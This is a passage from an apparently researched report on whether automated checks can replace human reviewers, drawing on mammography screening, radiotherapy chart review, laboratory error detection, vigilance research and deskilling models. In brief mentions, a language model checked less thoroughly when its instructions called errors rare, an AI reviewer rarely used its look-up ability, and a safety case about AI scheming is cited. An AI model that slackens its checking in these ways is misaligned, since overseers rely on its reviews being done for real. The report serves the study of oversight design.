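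A rule that a new arrangement must catch every cancer the old one would have caught would protect whichever arrangement came first. Suppose that screening already used one reader and AI, and someone proposed replacing the AI with a second person. On the figures from Kelly and colleagues, the change would catch 40 more cancers before arbitration but miss 231 that would otherwise have been caught, and few programmes would accept it.

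A simple count of cancers isn't good enough either. Finding a slow-growing tumour three years early may do little for a woman, and some such tumours would never have caused harm, while a missed triple-negative cancer can be fatal. The fairest measure is the number of interval cancers, particularly large or aggressive ones, because detecting more harmless tumours doesn't reduce it. But measuring it precisely takes years and enormous numbers of women, as MASAI's wide confidence interval shows.

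England has now begun a trial big enough to attempt this. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported the launch of EDITH in November, with nearly 700,000 women due to take part over three years. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial will compare ordinary double reading with AI as the second reader and with AI triage. An alternative must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women to count as a worthwhile improvement. A separate test allows no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Secondary outcomes include interval cancers and the size, type and grade of the tumours. The interval cancer results will require more than three years of follow-up.

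Replacing the second reader with AI in London would have found about 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 after arbitration, well short of EDITH's target. That need not rule it out. 张 (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that the NHS will change its practice only if reading with AI proves as safe and effective as the current method, which is a lower standard than finding more cancers. For a service short of radiologists, equal results with a third less reading time would be worthwhile, provided that the interval cancers don't turn out to be worse.

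Missed cancers deserve more weight when they are concentrated in an identifiable group, partly because a screening programme can act on them. In London, the AI arrangement found fewer cancers than two humans did on images from Siemens machines, which had supplied only 0.9% of the AI's training images. That comparison is based on 35 cancers, and Kelly and colleagues found no such weakness in their larger sample. If the weakness were real, centres could keep two human readers for those images.

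The balance between cancers gained and cancers lost can also change after a programme has accepted it. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI silently on live screening at 12 London sites, with a threshold based on mammograms from 2016, it flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, while the first human readers recalled 4% to 5%. Newer X-ray machines were probably part of the reason. The team raised the threshold after about two weeks, and the AI's recall rates at the two services fell to 6.7% and 10%. A higher threshold also makes the AI miss more cancers, so each adjustment changes which cancers the programme gains and loses.

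## Which errors found by hospital physicists and laboratory staff can automatic checks find?

Much of a hospital physicist's checking, unlike reading a mammogram, involves comparing one record with another, which computers do well. Radiotherapy, which treats cancer with beams of radiation, depends on a long chain of such records. Hospital laboratories have automated more of their checking, and their software already releases many blood results without human review.

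### What the physicist checks before treatment

A patient due for radiotherapy first has a CT scan. A radiation oncologist outlines the tumour on it and prescribes a total dose, measured in grays (Gy), and a number of sessions. A planner then uses software to choose the angles, shapes and strengths of the beams. The finished plan goes into a second system, which holds the patient's chart and treatment schedule.

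Before a patient's first radiotherapy session, a physicist reviews the treatment plan and chart. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) sets out the minimum professional standard for this review in the United States. The physicist checks, for example, that the dose in the plan matches the prescription, that the planner used the right scan and that the plan accounts for any earlier radiotherapy.

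One common error is a wrong figure in the instructions for positioning the patient. Staff mark a reference point on the patient's skin at the scan, and a note tells them how far to move the couch from there before treatment. *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy* (Liu, Bush and colleagues, 2019) describes a case at Stanford in which the note was wrong and the dose in the first session was off by 4.8%. A program can catch this error by comparing the note with the plan. The Stanford team also wrote a script that generates the note from the plan, so nobody has to type the figures. Reports of this error fell by 84% after the team introduced the script and an automatic plan checker.

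Other plans are internally consistent but wrong for the patient. Suppose a patient had radiotherapy years ago at another hospital, and someone forgets to tick the box for previous treatment. The new plan may match its prescription and still raise the lifetime dose to healthy tissue above what it can tolerate. The records in the chart all agree, so a program that compares them finds no error. A physicist might know about the earlier treatment from a meeting or an email.

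### How many errors physicists catch

Published figures for the effectiveness of this review range from 38% to 67%, mainly because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 63% | Serious reported incidents that the review could have caught |
| 51% | All reported events that the review caught or could have caught |
| 38% | Detectable errors that reached the review and that physicists did catch |
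| 67% | Planted errors that physicists caught in a test |

The 63% comes from a 2012 study by Eric Ford and colleagues, who drew on 4,407 incident reports from two clinics. They judged which safety checks could have caught each serious incident, so the figure assumes that the review is done properly. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) cites the same study's estimate that physics review and the other checks together would stop 97% of errors, which also assumes that the checks work as intended.

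Gopan and colleagues (2016) examined what physicists had done in practice, using one department's log of 356 events. The review caught or could have caught 180 of them. Physicists had the chance to catch 125 of these and caught 47, or 38%. This is the best of the four figures for everyday practice, but it could be too high or too low, because the log leaves out errors that physicists quietly corrected and errors that nobody noticed.

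The 67% comes from a later test in which researchers put 17 serious errors into six invented charts. Eight physicists had 113 chances in all to catch one. Nealon and colleagues got a similar result with automatically produced plans, in which eight physicists found 27 of 40 planted errors (68%). With a checklist, the physicists found 35 of 40, although by then they had also practiced with this kind of plan.

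### What automatic checkers cover

The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM)'s most detailed guidance on the review is the Task Group 275 report, *Strategies for Effective Physics Plan and Chart Review in Radiation Therapy* (Ford, Conroy and colleagues, 2020). Few physicists could work through its whole list of checks for every patient. In *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), eight physicists gave a median estimate of 73 minutes to complete the list for a complex plan.

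Papers count the items on the list differently (135, 151 or 171), which affects their estimates of how much of it a program could cover. Xu and colleagues count 151 and report that the task group considered 80 of them (53%) fully automatable. *Computer automation for physics chart check should be adopted in clinic* (Clouser, Chen and Rong, 2021) counts 171, of which 109 (64%) are fully or partly automatable. "Partly" means that a program can confirm that a document exists, such as a consent form, but not that its contents are right. Automating 64% of the items would not necessarily catch 64% of the errors.

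Three developers at the University of Maryland, where Xu and colleagues work, thought that most of the remaining 71 items could be automated further. For example, the Maryland program checks prescriptions against the hospital's treatment guidelines, which the task group had considered impossible for a program. It can do this because doctors there fill in an electronic template instead of writing prescriptions by hand. The developers were rating what their own tools could do, and they didn't test the ratings on real errors.

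Staff also add checks to these programs as they discover new kinds of error. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* (Xia, LaHurd and colleagues, 2020) describes a program at the Cleveland Clinic that grew from 15 checks to 27. One check was added after an error that nobody had foreseen. The planning software finds the edge of the patient's body from a density threshold, and a planner could accidentally change the threshold's units, which would affect the calculated dose. Reported planning errors fell from 3.4% to 1.5% of plans after the clinic introduced the program, but the clinic was also improving its checklists and standard documents during those years.

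### A chart checker tested on approved plans

*Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026) describes a program that compares more than 50 items in about ten seconds. Of the 463 plans it checked before any physicist had reviewed them, 48.6% contained at least one error, as did 37.1% of the 159 plans it checked after physicists had approved them.

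The two percentages don't give the physicists' catch rate, because they describe different sets of plans. Also, most of the errors in the first set were minor. A typical one was a mismatch between the type of X-ray image the doctor ordered and the type staff scheduled. When the developers added a check for this mismatch, the share of plans found to have an error rose from about 25% to about 55%, although planners had presumably been making the same mistake before.

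Semeniuk and Wroe found that physicists were good at catching severe errors, such as a wrong dose or treatment site. But wrong or incomplete couch instructions still got past them, and these errors can matter a great deal.

The study doesn't report how often the program missed errors or raised false alarms. The program found gaps in the outlines of tumours and organs, while people found most of the other outline faults, which made up nearly 40% of all outline errors. A gap is a geometric fault that a simple rule can describe, but someone has to interpret the scan to see that an outline surrounds the wrong tissue. The program also left the doctor's written directive for a person to check, and the most common fault there was a missing note about earlier radiotherapy.

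### The debate over replacing the manual check

Medical physicists Edward Clouser and Quan Chen debated whether automatic checks should replace manual ones in the 2021 article with Rong. Clouser, who favoured replacement, pointed out that urgent charts arrive late on a Friday, when physicists are tired, and that computers don't get tired. Automatic checks can also run while the planner is still working, so the planner can correct errors before several other people have handled the plan.

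Chen objected that much of a chart is free text and scanned faxes, and that a program can't catch an error its developers didn't foresee. His example of an error in the records themselves was the unticked box for previous treatment. He also argued that the software would need constant maintenance because hospitals differ in equipment and naming conventions.

In reply, Clouser agreed with nearly all of this and said that full automation was a goal that hospitals could not yet reach. He argued that when a physicist has information the program lacks, it should be added to the program, and that coded rules preserve lessons from past incidents that staff forget. Chen accepted that programs should compare well-structured data, but thought that talking to colleagues often uncovers the cause of an error. He worried that users would overestimate what a tool checks, and that physicists who relied on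 it would be out of practice when a new treatment made it obsolete.

Chen's point about free text has weakened since 2021, because language models can now read a faxed letter, but his point about the unticked box is still strong. Clouser's answer works if the earlier treatment is recorded somewhere the program can reach, such as the other hospital's database, but not if a colleague only mentioned it in a meeting.

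The two men later worked on the same tool at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, which combines automatic and manual checks. *Development of a hybrid automated chart checking, data collection, and analysis system* (Clouser, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 7,882 chart reviews over about four years. The program found 3,718 errors and people found 4,148. In the first three months people found about twice as many errors as the program, but in the last quarter of 2024 the program found 233 and people found 162.

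People recorded all 71 of the errors serious enough to reject a plan, but this is weak evidence for keeping human reviewers because the program could label errors only as minor or major. Among the errors labelled major, people found 437 and the program found 242. The tool credits each error to only one finder, so we can't tell from these counts how many of the errors the physicists found would also have been found by the program, or the reverse.

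### Five physicists and 20 automatic plans

Software can now outline the organs and produce the whole plan, which leaves fewer chances for human error. Someone still has to enter the prescription and the safety margin, the extra tissue around the tumour that allows for movement. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicists would notice errors in those entries. They used a prototype of such software to produce 20 prostate cancer plans, five of them from wrong entries, and asked five physicists to review them all.

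Two plans had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy. The paper reports that 80% of these errors were caught, but there are three wrong prescriptions in its text and only two in its list of plans. If two is correct, the reported catches come to 7 out of 10, or 70%. Nobody objected to a correct prescription.

Four of the plans had the wrong margins, which were much harder to catch. The margins were 3 mm in every direction, but the hospital's standard for the prostate was 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere. The software aimed the dose at a target that was too small and covered it well, so the plan looked good. When the dose was measured against the correct target, the typical dose to the prostate area was below the required minimum.

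Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four, but they also objected to 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans whose margins were correct. The physicist with 14 false alarms flagged 18 of the 20 plans in total. Flagging 18 plans at random would include all four bad ones 63% of the time, so catching all four is very weak evidence of that physicist's skill.

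Court and colleagues tried two ways of making the errors more visible. In half of the plans, the target's name included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin", but the physicists seem to have paid little attention to the names. Later the researchers added a reference outline 5 mm from the tumour, which didn't help either. Different programs draw the same margin slightly differently, so a correct outline can look wrong beside the reference.

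The most useful information was the margin that the user had typed. The physicists had the hospital's standard margins but not the form with the entries for each patient, so they had to work out the margin in millimetres from a three-dimensional shape. A program with access to both could have flagged all four plans and none of the other 16. It would also flag a margin that a doctor had reduced on purpose, so someone would still need to ask whether the change was deliberate. Court and colleagues want the software to fill in each hospital's standard margins by default and warn users who change them, which would deal with the error before any review.

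All five physicists worked at one hospital, and the study left out the oncologists and radiation therapists who also check plans. Its finding about margins is still convincing, because the physicists failed in opposite ways, either by not checking or by objecting to nearly everything.

### How laboratories release results automatically

In a hospital laboratory, software can check each blood result against a set of rules and send it to the doctor if it passes them all. The rules typically require that the analyser was working, the sample was usable, the result lies within set limits and it fits the patient's other results. Staff review the results that fail, so, as with Meta's low-risk code, a low error rate among the released results doesn't show that the software is the better reviewer.

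One of the usual rules is a delta check, which compares a result with the same patient's previous one and holds it if the difference is too large:

hold the result if |new result − previous result| > limit

The limit can also be a percentage, and the rule usually applies only if the previous result is recent. Delta checks work best for quantities that change slowly. Red blood cells live for about four months, so their average volume is normally stable from day to day. If it was 92 femtolitres on Monday and 78 on Wednesday, the second sample may have come from someone else. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is less suitable because it can rise quickly in kidney failure and drop within hours during dialysis. A tight limit would hold correct results from many ill patients, and a loose one would let more errors through.

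### Blood from the wrong patient

Sometimes a nurse or doctor draws blood from one patient and labels the tube with another's name, an error laboratories call "wrong blood in tube". The analyser measures the blood correctly and the results may be plausible, so the mistake can't be detected from the sample alone. A delta check, which compares a result with the named patient's earlier one, can detect it if there is an earlier result and the two patients differ enough on that test. If the earlier sample was the mislabelled one, the check will hold back the new, correct result instead.

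A learned model can combine changes across several tests, including changes too small to trigger a delta check individually. Rosenbaum and Baron (2018), in *Using Machine Learning-Based Multianalyte Delta Checks to Detect Wrong Blood in Tube Errors*, simulated mislabelled samples and trained a model on the changes in 11 tests. Given one mislabelled and one correct sample, the model would rate the mislabelled one as more suspicious 97% of the time, considerably better than any delta check on a single test.

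*Identifying mislabelled samples* (Farrell, 2021) compared eight models with laboratory staff at judging whether current and previous results for salts, urea and creatinine, taken no more than a week apart, came from the same person. The staff, who reviewed 500 sets of results, were right 77.8% of the time. The best model was right 92.1% of the time, and a simple decision tree was right 86.5% of the time. Farrell and Giannoutsos (2022) also found that models did better than staff with blood counts.

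In *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2022), Farrell let staff see the model's verdict before they made the final decision on 510 sets of results:

| | Model alone | Staff who saw the model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled samples caught | 90.6% | 73.7% |
| Correct samples passed | 94.5% | 88.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 81.2% |

The staff overruled the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which made the results worse in both respects. They saw only the same few numbers as the model, so they couldn't add a fact it lacked, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. In a real laboratory, they might phone the ward and learn that the patient had just had dialysis.

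Half of the samples in that test were mislabelled, far more than any laboratory would see. Surveys of samples sent for blood transfusion suggest that about one in 2,000 is mislabelled. At that rate, 10,000 samples would include five errors. The model would catch four or five of them and wrongly flag about 550 correct samples, or roughly 120 false alarms for each catch. A laboratory would therefore have to set a much stricter threshold and accept more misses, or use the model only where taking a second sample is easy. This doesn't justify going back to manual review, because staff would raise about twice as many false alarms.

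### Which catches moved to machines

Automatic checks have most readily taken over finding errors that show up as a disagreement between two records, such as wrong couch instructions, mismatched doses and missing approvals. They could easily find wrong margins too, once the program can read what the user entered. Detecting blood from the wrong patient takes a learned model, because the evidence is spread over several results. Tests of this have so far used simulated errors. It is still mostly physicists and doctors who judge whether an outline surrounds the right tissue and who notice earlier treatments that nobody recorded.

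You can't reliably tell whether a check can be automated from how hard it is for a person. Dozens of small metal leaves shape each radiotherapy beam, and the Maryland physicists considered comparing all their positions by hand too tedious to be practical. Their program compares the positions automatically. Semeniuk and Wroe's program doesn't, because the database it reads doesn't contain them, so the physicist still has to check them. Anyone in the treatment room can see the marks on a patient's skin, but Xia, Sintay and colleagues note that checking their location against the plan may still need a person.

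## What is gained and what is lost when the person is removed?

Removing a human reviewer eliminates that person's false alarms and missed problems, but also loses the problems they would have caught. The gain is therefore largest where human review was weakest, and psychologists have measured several of its weaknesses. The losses are harder to measure, and some claims about them are supported only by argument.

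### Where human review is weakest

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of watching. Norman Mackworth reproduced the decline in the laboratory by asking Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also fell after half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth found a break or feedback on performance could reduce or prevent the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, which casts doubt on the main safeguard in the Swiss pharmacies, an instruction to work attentively.

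The decline is much less certain in real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) tracked 360 mammogram readers in England as they read images from more than a million women. Their cancer detection did not fall over 200 women in a row, which took most readers more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% at the start of a session to 3.2% by the 200th woman, and most of the avoided recalls would have been false alarms. An earlier Norwegian study did find a small decline, with about 5% fewer cancers detected after 100 cases. The English readers chose their own pace and breaks, which a radar operator can't do. A machine that doesn't tire is probably most useful where people can't set their own pace, as was the case for Anthropic's testers, who blocked fewer dangerous commands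 as their sessions went on.

People also miss more when there is little to find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added the mammograms of 50 women with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1% of the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, half of them with cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the radiologists knew they were in a study for the second reading.

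Most research attributes such misses to a shift in the decision threshold. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain that people can still tell targets from harmless items but demand more evidence before reporting one. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame drifting attention instead. A program with a fixed threshold has neither problem. A language model may be less consistent, since the one Lijo tested checked far less when its instructions described errors as rare.

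A third weakness is over-trust in machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

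This is a better argument against showing people the machine's answer first than for removing them. The machine alone would have been wrong on all 12 mammograms, but the most experienced radiologists corrected nearly half of its mistakes.

Seeing a machine fail makes people more careful, but apparently not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly since the failure.

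Finally, second checkers rely on the first. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others checked boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot marked every defect correctly until the last part of the experiment, when it missed five. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students following the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched almost the entire surface of the boards, so those following the robot had probably looked at defects without noticing them.

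Nurses often have to check each other's medicines. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* cites observations that even where nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Checks that the first nurse had influenced did not significantly reduce errors. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a nurse explained the attitude to a repeated dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

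Removing a check like that would lose very little, but hiding the first checker's result might make the check useful again. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) found that second inspectors who saw the first inspector's marks spent less time searching, while those who didn't see them showed no loss of effort. Pairs found more than individuals whether or not the second inspector saw the marks.

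### The errors that a stricter algorithm leaves behind

How much a reviewer can contribute also depends on the machine they are checking. Face-recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the software mistakes two different people for the same person. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, October 2026) reported how well people catch the false matches that remain.

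The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on nearly nine million pairs of photographs and selected false matches in three bands. The first band held pairs that the software matched at a lenient setting, which allows one false match in 1,000 comparisons, but not at a setting that allows one in 10,000. The third held pairs that it still matched at a setting that allows only one in 100,000. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person, without knowing the software's result. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the first band and 21% in the third.

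The remaining errors are harder for a human reviewer to catch because the threshold has already removed the easy ones. Two people with only a general resemblance get a middling similarity score, and a strict setting rejects them. The pairs that still pass are the closest lookalikes in the collection, and faces that the software scores as similar tend to look alike to people too. The same thing can happen wherever the first check removes the errors that a second one would have found most easily.

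The stricter setting is still far safer. In a million comparisons between different people, the lenient setting would produce 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them would let through about 85. The strict setting would produce 10, and reviewers who accept 21% would let through about two. Removing the reviewers would therefore let through more than 900 additional false matches at the lenient setting and about eight at the strict one, though each of those eight could lead to a wrongful arrest.

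These numbers are only rough. Edakoth and colleagues made the task harder than usual by choosing the most similar pairs in each band, but easier by using clear photographs and hiding the software's verdict. The volunteers also wrongly rejected a third of the pairs that showed the same person. The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but the rate at which people accepted false matches varied almost twofold between algorithms, so an agency that intends to keep human reviewers should test them with the software before buying it.

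### Errors that nobody specified

Petrov and Ahuja both noticed something wrong that no rule described, but a few cases aren't enough to estimate how often people catch such problems. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) makes a strong argument, though only an argument, that nobody can know beforehand whether a safety analysis has covered every failure, because new kinds of failure become known only through incidents, often years later.

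The nearest thing to evidence concerns omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI checks of clinical notes. Five kinds of remedy, including reworded instructions and extra votes, failed to fix it.

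People don't seem to have this blind spot. The same paper cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as other errors. But they caught only a quarter to a third of either, and the task was different, so this doesn't show that doctors would find more omissions than the AI.

A checklist or simple program can look for an omission once someone knows that it matters. A language model, unlike a fixed rule, can also object to something nobody described in advance. Removing the person therefore does lose something, but how much is unknown, and keeping a person doesn't necessarily prevent the loss. Siddique warns that engineers who start from an AI's list of hazards tend to think within its categories, and guesses that they spend 60% to 70% of their effort verifying what the AI found. If the person is there to notice the unexpected,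 it makes more sense for them to look first and for the AI to search for gaps afterwards.

### Facts outside the record, and the choice to wait

A pharmacist can phone the doctor to learn what the record leaves out. An automated check that relies only on the record can miss a decisive fact, which is known as the broken-leg problem. The evidence for this problem comes more from individual cases than from statistics.

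Programs can also gather more data. A language model could query another hospital's database, or send the doctor a question and interpret the reply. But it would first have to detect that information was missing, and OpenAI's reviewer for coding agents rarely uses its ability to look things up. A language model would also miss information that a colleague volunteers in the corridor.

People can also decide to wait or refuse when the evidence doesn't settle a question, as Petrov did. The evidence that they do this well is anecdotal, and there is at least one counterexample. Three weeks before Petrov's decision, Soviet controllers ordered a Korean airliner shot down. A program can also wait or refuse, and Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that AI systems abstain when the evidence they have retrieved is weak or contradictory.

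However, knowing when to abstain is a separate ability from being accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach a reliability of 76%, one needed human review of 29.6% of cases and the other 39.2%. Deferring a case also requires someone to review it. If an organisation has let all its reviewers go, the program can only stop, which may be safe for a prescription that can wait until morning but isn't for the controls of an aircraft in flight.

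### Copies that fail together

A pharmacist who misunderstands a drug puts the customers of one pharmacy at risk, but an error in a program is repeated in every copy of it. There is very strong evidence that software fails in this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, which cost the firm over $460 million. Neither program was a reviewer, but a faulty update to an automated check could spread just as quickly.

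People vary less than this argument assumes. In one part of the study *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people sorted cases of which 10% were positive. Individuals missed more than half of the positive cases, and combining more people's judgements did not reduce the misses. A majority vote doesn't help when each person is more likely to miss an error than to catch it. If each of three people independently misses 60% of the rare errors, a majority vote misses 65%. If one objection were enough to stop a case, the three would miss only 22%, but they would raise more false alarms.

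Companies can limit uniform failure by releasing updates gradually, keeping the previous version ready and using checks of different designs. Uniformity also makes faults easier to correct, because an engineer can apply the same fix to every copy, while a hospital has to retrain its staff one by one. The danger is therefore greatest just after an update, or when a fault goes unnoticed for a long time.

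### Someone who can be held to account

Accountability concerns who ought to answer for a decision, so catch rates can't settle it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that one must be able to trace a decision to a person who understood the system and could influence it. Naming a manager isn't enough if the manager neither understands the system nor can change it. The paper gives the example of a ration shop in India that denied food under Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, where no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal.

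Many human reviewers don't meet this condition either. A programmer who approves the hundredth command of the day without reading it takes responsibility for a decision they hardly made. Such a reviewer may be useful mainly as someone to blame, which is how Petrov thought his investigators were treating him.

A common argument for automation is that a program can log everything. Kasneci and Kasneci want every action to leave a record of the evidence, the uncertainty at the time and the rule that authorised it. Investigators would learn more from that record than from a tired reviewer's memory. But keeping records doesn't compensate victims or take away anyone's licence, so the law still has to make a person or company liable for what the program does.

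### Reports of near misses

When a pharmacist phones a doctor about a wrong dose, the doctor learns of the mistake, and a report can warn other hospitals. A program that repeatedly blocks the same error without alerting anyone may leave its cause in place. This loss is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of examples, such as a check the Cleveland Clinic added to its radiotherapy software after an unforeseen error. Siddique points out that outsiders can seldom see companies' incident databases because of concerns about liability and trade secrets, which makes the value of such reports hard to measure.

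People are also unreliable reporters, as the Lion Air crew's incomplete log entry showed. A program can record every error it catches, so reporting could improve when a machine takes over, but only if someone reads the records and finds out why the errors keep happening.

### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the routine work that keeps operators skilled, yet still depends on them when something abnormal happens. As a result, they face the hardest cases with little practice. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they rarely have to take over.

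The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could also explain the fall.

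*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a trial published in June 2026, covered 5,013 procedures by 13 doctors and found no significant loss of skill after they used AI. The seven inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before using AI and 39.5% while using it. When they worked without AI again, the figure was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from the start. The six experienced doctors did not get significantly worse either. With so few doctors, the trial could have missed a modest loss. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, describes the evidence as inconsistent, which seems right. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

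The evidence from aviation is more consistent. Gan and Gan cite a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience. Another study found that pilots who rely on automation keep their control skills better than the thinking skills needed for manual flight. Reviewing is mostly thinking, so reviewers who rely on automated checks may lose the skills they need most.

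Some skills can disappear without harm. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later they no longer need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications. Reviewers' skills could also disappear without harm, but only if machines learn to handle the cases they now get wrong.

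### Why a better checker can leave people less able to check

Gan and Gan's September 2026 paper models an organisation with both an automatic checker and human reviewers. The reviewers' skill fades without practice or training, both of which cost money, and the organisation decides how much of each to pay for. Now and then the checker stops working and the reviewers have to find errors without it.

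Three sources of evidence help to distinguish an error from correct work, and they add up:

d² = basic evidence + human skill + checker

If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of correct work, the share of errors it detects is:

detection rate = Φ(d − 1.645)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. In the paper's example, the basic evidence, which takes no special training to use, is 0.25. A weak checker adds 2.25 and a strong one adds 16.

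Suppose the reviewers have no special skill and the organisation considers paying for one unit of it. That unit raises the detection rate from 47% to 59% with the weak checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.4% with the strong one. The unit costs the same in both cases, so an organisation with a strong checker buys less skill, even though in this example it bears the full cost of every missed error and knows that skills fade.

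The next table shows the result after the checker has worked without a break for a long time:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When the strong checker fails, the reviewers detect only slightly more than the 12.6% that people with no special training would detect. They recover because the organisation immediately starts training them again.

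Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. The model also assumes that human skill and the checker can substitute for each other, whereas some tools make expertise more valuable. Even within the model, the strong checker is better on average. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one using the weak checker. During failures alone, the organisation with the strong checker misses more errors, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. This difference matters most if errors are more common during failures, for example because a change to the system both disables the checker and introduces new faults.

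Liability also matters in the model. With the medium checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from missed errors keeps so little skill that it detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

Promising to retrain people after a failure isn't enough, because training takes time. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill per period and training takes four periods to have an effect, they must start with about 1.37 times the skill they need (1 ÷ 0.9³). Some regulators therefore require regular practice. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. For people who supervise AI agents, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks,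 and planted test items.

In the model, keeping human reviewers skilled enough to detect at least half of all errors during any failure of the checker would raise the costs of the organisation with the strong checker by about 15%. The organisation could also detect about half of errors by accepting more false alarms while the checker is down. Raising the limit on false alarms from 5% to 20% of correct work would increase detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%. If the organisation has a second checker, or can safely delay decisions until the first one works again, it may need little or no human skill in reserve.

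An organisation can measure its reserve of reviewing skill by switching off the checker and giving reviewers cases with planted errors. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases could distinguish reviewers who detect half of the errors from those who detect 90%. The test would be too imprecise to show how much skill reviewers had lost since the previous period.

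## Should the machine replace the person, work beside the person, or only be able to stop things?

An organisation that keeps both a machine check and a human reviewer has to decide whose verdict counts when they disagree. There are four main arrangements:

- The machine decides alone.
- An alarm counts only if both the machine and the person accept it.
- Either of them can raise the alarm.
- The machine decides the clear cases and sends uncertain or disputed ones to a person.

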